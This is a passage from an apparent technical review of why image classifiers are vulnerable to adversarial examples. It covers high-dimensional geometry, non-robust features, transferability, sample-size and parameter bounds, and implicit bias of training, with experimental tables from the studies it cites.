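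These estimates may be too optimistic about what training can achieve, because a classifier whose errors fall in the chosen region may not be learnable. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) required the errors to fall on images whose labels are about as uncertain as those of the images leading classifiers get wrong. This lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy in every setting they tried.

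In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derived a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. An input is safe from perturbations of size ε only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves less than a trillionth of the volume. So a robust classifier can exist in n dimensions only if nearly all of at least one class's data lies in a volume of at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region assigned to that class.

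Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier does exist if the regions are also well separated, with gaps of more than 2ε. The classifier assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's region. In one of their examples, on a sphere, points of one class are equally likely to lie at any distance up to 0.1 from a pole, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second. The cube and sphere theorems of Shafahi and colleagues don't apply here, because the density at the pole is unbounded.

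The proof gives no general way to learn such a classifier from data. Ordinary training can miss it through boundary tilting, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that an attacker has many directions in which to push an input off a low-dimensional manifold. Human vision seems to resist small perturbations fairly well, which is another reason to think that natural images allow robust classification.

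### Errors that random noise does not find

In high dimensions, testing a classifier with random noise also misses errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The networks' median test accuracy was 95.8%, but a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, the researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations no larger than a set multiple of the smallest successful attack.

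| Largest random perturbation, relative to the attack | Vulnerable images that any of 2,000 trials broke |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

On ImageNet's larger photographs, which have about 150,000 features each, perturbations up to ten times the size of the attack fooled one standard network on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

Sutton and colleagues proved that if the boundary near an image is flat, the chance that random noise crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of features. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary counts, and in 3,072 dimensions that part is typically 1/55 of the noise's length. Noise ten times the size of the attack would cross a flat boundary less than once in 50 million trials. The networks failed far more often than that, so their boundaries are not flat at such distances. Even so, passing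 a noise test is weak evidence of robustness. Training on noisy images helped as little as it had in Goodfellow and colleagues' test on digits, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

### What happens as images get larger

Most of these measurements used tiny images. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a much broader test of whether more features make networks easier to fool. They used three sets of large images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators, which the network had to tell apart. They shrank the images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, keeping the content the same, and trained separate networks at each size. Three of the four architectures were convolutional, and the fourth was built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Each architecture came in four versions: undefended, with JPEG compression of the inputs, with a denoising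 step, and with adversarial training. This made 192 networks in all.

They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. For vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class's box had about the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 × 96 pixels, the equivalent sides were about 0.05. These estimates are rough because most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of far fewer originals. Still, for classes this compact, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

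The networks nevertheless became easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the average squared change per feature at which attacks succeeded on 90% of images. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, even for the most robust network at each size. Because the number of features rose 39-fold, the total l2 size of the perturbation still grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, while the l2 size of the images grew about sixfold. Forcing a particular wrong answer took an average squared change only about two to four times as large.

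These results don't show whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the architecture of neural networks. But it almost certainly isn't a limit on every classifier. A classifier could average a 400-pixel image down to 64 pixels and pass it to the smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change per feature as fooling the smaller network. Its clean accuracy would be that of the smaller network, which was typically lower than the larger network's.

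## The view that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. The earlier explanations attribute them to linear arithmetic, loosely constrained boundaries or high-dimensional geometry. In the 2019 account, photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice. These patterns predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not favor visible features such as ears and tails over the faint patterns, so the network uses both, and an attacker can change its answer by changing the faint patterns alone.

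### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this debate, a feature is any number that can be computed from the input, such as how furry an image looks, and not only a raw value like a pixel's brightness. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. As before, S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and E is the average over inputs. Ilyas and colleagues give these definitions:

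- f is useful if E( y · f(x) ) is at least some positive number ρ, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label;
- f is robustly useful if E( min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ) is at least some positive number γ, so that f still tends to have the right sign after the worst allowed change;
- f is a useful non-robust feature if it is useful, but its average after the worst allowed change is negative.

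Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. Robustness also depends on the norm, which people choose and which need not match how the data vary. Suppose input A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while input B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, the sign of A gives the right class 84% of the time and the sign of B 98% of the time. An accurate classifier should rely mostly on B, but a change of 0.2 moves B from one class's average to the other's, while A would have to change by 2. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data like these, adversarial training acts as if every input varied more than it does, which lowers B's weight relative to A's.

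### How the most accurate classifier can be the easiest to fool

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. In one version of it, each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and the following features:

- one reliable feature, which equals y in 95% of inputs and −y in the other 5%;
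- 10,000 weak features, each an independent normal draw with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak feature is right 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of the average drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its 95% accuracy against any budget below 1.

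No cleverer classifier can escape this conflict:

1. Take an input of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose reliable feature is misleading.
2. Inputs with a misleading reliable feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong.
3. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked inputs from step 1 right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

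At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself. As in the linear argument, many tiny changes add up, but here the classifier's weights follow real information about the class. In boundary tilting, the classifier gives weight to a direction that carries no information about the class.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. A classifier trained only on the more strongly correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy on unperturbed images but lowered robustness.

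### Training images without the fragile patterns

A theoretical model cannot show that photographs contain such patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They treated the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, which the network uses to compute class scores, as its features.

1. Train a network adversarially, with an l2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say of a bird, and pick another training image at random.
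3. Adjust the random image's pixels until the network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same numbers for it as for the bird.
4. Label the result "bird", and do the same for every training image.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary photographs.

Anything left over from the random image is unrelated to the new label, so it should not help the new network. The control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in step 1.

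| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| built with the robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| built with the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the architecture and training method cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture.

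The gain is limited to small budgets, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with l-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026). The network trained on the "robust" images kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found signs that the new network had gone back to using fragile patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed a possible reason, which is that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a training set cannot include the recognisable object without also including the fragile cues.

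### Learning from wrong labels

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does the reverse and leaves only fragile patterns to learn from.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Take a training image, say of a bird, and choose a wrong class, say "cat".
3. Use PGD to perturb the image, within an l2 budget of 0.5 (about two steps out of 255 per colour value), so that the network classifies it as a cat.
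4. Store the image with the label "cat". To a person, it is a mislabelled bird.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. In another, they used a fixed rule that changed each class to the next, so every bird was labeled "cat". They also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

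| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| wrong, by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test severe because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class. A network that learned from visible content would therefore call real birds cats. On CIFAR-10, the new network followed the rule for only 16.2% of test images and gave the correct class for 43.7%. It must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, 65.5% of answers followed the rule and 5.8% were correct.

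The online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature unrelated to the labels, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh estimated that such leakage explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88% on randomly relabelled images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule avoids this problem. A cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9 for this feature, so the feature points strongly to the wrong class.

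In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that something like copying takes place, but copying a network's random quirks would not help to classify new photographs, so the copied features must be useful in themselves.

### Is the definition too loose?

The formal definition is weaker than the experiments. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) took a useful, robust feature and added a fragile quantity unrelated to the class. The sum still meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. The tilted score x₁ + 100x₂ from the boundary-tilting argument is one such feature. Nakkiran, another commenter, called the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data.

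Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such cases, but their experiment shows that these cases cannot be the full explanation. If attacks changed only the useless part, nothing a network learned from the perturbations in the relabelled images would apply to ordinary photographs. Under the fixed rule, the network would link the robust part to the wrong class and do worse than chance.

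*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied a stricter standard. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary image features, other learning methods should also be able to build good representations from them alone, without labels. The paper concluded that non-robust features are not real features in this sense. The relabelling experiment still shows that these patterns help to predict labels, but a pattern that helps a network choose among ten labels may be of little use for anything else.

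### How often adversarial examples transfer

The thesis also offers an explanation of transfer, which researchers had known about from the start. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, to an average of 0.1 per pixel, 43% of the examples fooled the network trained on the other half, while random noise caused under 3% errors. A network of a different size, trained on the same half as the original network, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples.

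*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) reports that adversarial examples often transfer between quite different methods, including non-neural ones such as support vector machines and decision trees.

Making a second network repeat a particular mistake is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose in advance. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 100 images that all five networks classified correctly and made examples against either one network or four at once.

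| Attack | Typical change per colour value, out of 255 | Success against a network not used in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| untargeted, made on one network | 23 | 61% to 95% |
| untargeted, made on four networks | 17 | 94% to 100% |
| targeted, made on one network | 23 | 0% to 4% |
| targeted, made on four networks | 30 | 11% to 46% |

These changes are large compared with the usual budget of 8. Examples with a typical change below 2 still fooled the network they were made for, but transferred poorly to other networks.

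Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the images made using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen target.

Targeted attacks later transferred better. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a network to produce the perturbations, which transferred from VGG19 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a 47% success rate. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, targeted PGD examples transfer about as often between networks with the same architecture, without special effort.

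A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes a model's answer on most images an attacker adds it to. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, credit Moosavi-Dezfooli with first reporting such patterns. Liu and colleagues note that images altered this way also fooled other ImageNet networks, although that work tested only untargeted attacks.

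### Why different models share a weakness

If fragile patterns are in the data, any two accurate models are likely to learn many of the same ones. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can lower all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 and fool any classifier that relies on their average. The same change works for every input of class +1, so it is also a universal perturbation for that class.

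To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs against one ResNet-50, relabelled them by the fixed rule, and trained five architectures on the result. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the expected result if the architectures share features, although five is a small sample.

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains transfer in a similar way. It holds that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so a perturbation along those weights should fool many models and work on many images. Both accounts attribute transfer to what models learn in common from the data. Unlike the fragile-pattern view, the linear account requires what they share to be linear, but does not require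 the attacked patterns to predict the class.

Evidence from large networks counts against the linear version. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. If the networks all resembled the same linear classifier, their gradients should be similar. However, for one image they studied closely, the networks' decision boundaries lay close together.

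These findings could be compatible if perturbations for different networks share a small component, hidden in large noise specific to each network. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such a component by averaging. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they computed perturbations against 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged the 2,700 results. They then tested the averages on four other networks, changing each colour value by 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. Average accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original photographs to 13.2%. Perturbations computed from just one of the four test networks lowered it only to 63.3%, even with that network included in the average.

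The averaged perturbations also had recognisable content. Menn and colleagues inverted them and asked twelve people to pick the original object's class from 20 options, which they did correctly 80.7% of the time. Menn and colleagues concluded that attacks work largely by subtracting features that people can recognise. This supports the idea that models share features of the data, but it contradicts the claim that those features are meaningless to people.

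### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples do not have to use shared patterns at all. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the PGD attack so that each step pursued two aims: to make the attacked network choose the wrong class, and to keep the ten others choosing the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the results were:

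| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Makes a newly trained network choose the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the network they were made to attack almost every time, but they did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He called them bugs because the errors were specific to the attacked network.

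He also built a task with no fragile patterns. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

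Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's bugs therefore cannot remove the whole weakness. They took Nakkiran's attack as further evidence about transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

### Measuring the mix

Both sides therefore accept that the two kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks produce each kind. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. They compared the copies' average output on the original image with their average output on the perturbed one. The score is close to 0 if the average output barely changes, which suggests a bug in the attacked network. It is about 1 if the output changes as much as it does between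 two ordinary images of the classes involved.

For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the mix depended strongly on the l-infinity budget:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, almost every successful example changed something the other copies of the network also relied on. Bugs were common only among the smallest perturbations, which fits the early finding that these transfer badly.

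The score measures transfer between copies of one architecture, so it cannot by itself prove that shared features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore ran other checks. They repeated Nakkiran's relabelling test and again found that a new network learned almost nothing from examples built not to transfer. They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images at random. After these changes, 95.1% of the examples made with ordinary PGD still produced the attacker's chosen class. Only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

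The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It reduced the share of successful examples scoring below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average l-infinity change needed to alter features that the copies shared stayed at 0.013, about 3 steps out of 255, compared with 0.051, or 13 steps, for an adversarially trained network.

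## The view that training settles on a fragile solution

Networks trained adversarially resist larger perturbations than networks trained ordinarily, even with the same architecture and the same photographs. Ordinary training therefore fails to find more robust networks that exist. Researchers have blamed this failure on too few training examples, too few parameters, and gradient descent, the standard training method.

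### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that training a robust classifier can require far more examples than training an accurate one. In the paper's main model, each input is the centre of its class, either v or −v, plus normally distributed noise in every feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of v is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner gets a single example of the first class and uses that example's features as the weights of a linear classifier.

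1. A new input of that class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right.
2. The weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute size is about 4.1. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, which fools the classifier almost every time.
3. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the average absolute weight falls to about 1.5. The same attack lowers the score by only 7,500, and more than 99% of inputs withstand it.

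In general, one training example is enough for clean accuracy at this kind of noise level, while the number of examples needed for robustness grows with ε²√n, where n is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can do much better. When examples are few, the best estimate of v is small in every feature, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input without exceeding the allowed perturbation. The training data then gives no information about which class the perturbed input belongs to. The same perturbation works against every algorithm that learned from those examples, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between models.

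The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single training example can again be enough. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a layer that does roughly this rounding greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

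Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. A shortage of training examples is a natural explanation for that gap. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

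More data does not always solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues trained their sphere classifier on 50 million points, and it still had errors close to typical inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can even widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network must be to fit its data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. For N training examples with n features each, a model with p parameters that fits the data closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

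√(N × n / p)

This assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, and that the inputs have the concentration property described earlier. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing any data. In high dimensions, a slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that it matches N random labels is at most about exp(−Nn/L²).
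2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
3. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about Nn/L².

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 features each. A model with 50,000 parameters could in principle fit them, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √3,072, or 55. If typical inputs are a distance of 1 apart, the output could then change by 1 when the input moves about a fiftieth of that distance. Lowering the constant to about 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

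ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 features each, so the same product is 2.8 trillion. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that real photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have features, so they estimated the requirement at 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative.

The law is weaker than these figures suggest because it concerns only the steepest point of the function, and a function can be very steep somewhere yet almost flat near most inputs. The figures also leave out constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, in which the square root is multiplied by at most 1/512. That would reduce the 55 above to about 0.1. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes some of the original assumptions,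 but the law still only rules out smooth small models and does not show that training will make a large model smooth.

### How gradient descent reaches a fragile network

Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the same training data. A training method's tendency to end at some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. Earlier theorems had described this bias for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss and very small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it moves towards a solution to the problem of finding the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The point it approaches satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum.

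Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that small parameters and robustness can conflict. Their simplest case has as many training examples as features. With 10,000 features, the first example has the value 100 in the first feature and 0 elsewhere, the second has 100 in the second feature and 0 elsewhere, and so on. Half of the examples are positive and half are negative. Two networks each have one ReLU unit per example, and each unit reads only its example's feature. The units for positive examples add to the score, and the units for negative examples subtract from it.

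| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each unit | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Constant added before the ReLU | −1 | 0 |
| Score of each training example | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| l2 change that reverses a decision | at least 50 | 2.8 |

An attacker can fool the fragile network on a positive example by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 features that belong to negative examples. The unit for each feature then outputs 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. Together, these units subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1. The same attack has no effect on the robust network, because the constant of −1 keeps each of those units at zero until its feature reaches 50. But the fragile network has smaller parameters, so gradient descent is biased towards it.

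The general theorem applies when training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. In that case, one small perturbation fools every network that gradient descent can converge to, at every training example and at any network width. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it is universal and transfers between networks. The proof requires fewer examples than features, but Vardi and colleagues saw the same effect beyond that limit. With up to 1,000 features and about 30 times as many random examples, a single perturbation reversed the label of every example near the minimum score, and these made up at least 92% of the examples. The results were nearly the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

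*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to new inputs and large training sets. Its data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The clusters are far apart, so neither class overlap nor high-dimensional geometry prevents robust classification.

A robust network can use one unit per cluster, with a negative constant that keeps the unit at zero for all other clusters. Near any input, the score then changes only along one cluster's direction. Gradient descent instead reaches a network that is sensitive to all k cluster directions, much like a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. An attacker can shift the input a little along each direction, and the effects add up. If both classes have a substantial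 share of the clusters, the perturbation needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With 100 clusters, it is about a tenth of the length of a cluster centre, ignoring constant factors.

The trained network still classifies new inputs well, as long as its training examples cover every cluster. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is far more robust, though no more accurate. So in the case Frei and colleagues study, adding data or parameters doesn't make the trained network more robust.

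*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves for a similar setting that each unit ends up close to an average of cluster centres, as Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*. Min and Vidal also showed that, on the same kind of data, gradient descent reaches a robust network if the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version of it. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, they proved that standard training alone produces a robust classifier for some clustered data. Implicit bias also matters under adversarial training. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that both the optimisation method and the architecture can change how robust the resulting network is.

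### Directions the data never vary in

Ordinary training also leaves some weights at their random starting values, as Melamed showed for data in a subspace. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with value 0. Each training step changes a first-layer weight by a multiple of its input, so the weights on these pixels never change. An attacker can exploit these untrained weights by slightly brightening the right pixels.

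The same applies to any combination of features that is zero throughout the training data, such as the difference between two pixels that are always equal. Real images have many directions that come close to this. Melamed found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, out of 3,072, and that 216 account for 95%. For two-layer networks whose data lie exactly in a subspace, the slope of the score in the unused directions is at least

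√(a × u / 2)

where a is the share of units active for that input and u is the share of directions unused. With half the units active and 90% of the directions unused, the slope is at least 0.47. It does not shrink as features are added, while the length of a typical input grows with √n. The attack is therefore small relative to the input, and one direction works for all inputs.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a broader account in which training creates the weakness. They picture all natural images as lying on a flat sheet inside a room. They argue that the decision boundary lies almost flat against this sheet, rather than standing upright and cutting it into regions as one might expect. Shallow dimples take the boundary below the images of one class and above those of the other. Training forms these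 dimples by bending the boundary a little past each misclassified image. This is easier than drawing a complicated border within the sheet, especially if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. An attacker then needs only a short vertical step to cross the boundary.

The model suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose cats lie above the first network's boundary and everything else lies below it. The attack moves birds up and labels them "cat", and moves cats down and labels them "deer". A new network trained on these images must place its boundary below the raised birds and above the lowered cats. This boundary is close to the first network's, so real cats fall on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues say that this explanation need not contradict the account based on non-robust features.

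They also measured perturbations and found them roughly perpendicular to the estimated image manifold. On its own, this is modest support, because a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has only about 18% of its length within any given set of 100 dimensions.

Bai, Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (February 2026), inserting pixels with a constant value into CIFAR-10 images. Although these pixels carry no information about the class, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, while its robustness to iterative white-box attacks fell. Resetting the inserted pixels to their original value after an attack restored the robustness. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had created steep slopes along the added pixels and that these slopes improved accuracy,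 as the dimpled manifold model would predict.

### Does longer training help?

Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so training does adjust the weights for those directions, but slowly. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that ordinary training usually stops before this process is complete. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it must be small enough for the directions in which the data vary most. If the spread in another direction is 100 times smaller, learning the right weight there takes about 10,000 (100²) times as many steps.

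This matters when the classes overlap slightly in the high-variance directions, so that fully separating them also requires the low-variance ones. Most examples are easy, so the loss soon becomes small and training appears to have finished. Second-order optimisation avoids the problem by adjusting the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss. Adversarial training may also help, because perturbed inputs vary more than the originals in the low-variance directions.

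An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), describes the experiments. On MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but robust accuracy kept rising for up to 1,000 passes. With an approximate second-order method and no adversarial training, robust accuracy reached about 80% at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard first-order method gave about 60% at 8/255, more than the 47% that an earlier study reported for adversarial training.

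These figures come from PGD attacks alone and are probably too high. Training long after the loss has reached zero keeps enlarging the scores, and very large scores can make PGD fail, as happened in Croce and Hein's tests. Confirming the gain would require testing with a stronger ensemble of attacks, such as AutoAttack.

Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals inside the network, did not improve with longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, which tends to place all training examples at a similar distance from the boundary instead of making the smallest distance as large as possible.

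The theorems of Haldar and colleagues cover only linear models, including networks with two linear layers, so they don't contradict the proof by Vardi and colleagues that training a ReLU network ends at a fragile solution even if it runs forever. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that fit the data also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest inputs, but this isn't always true in a ReLU network, as the 10,000-unit example shows. Whether longer training helps therefore depends on the data and the architecture.

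### Attacks that stay close to real data

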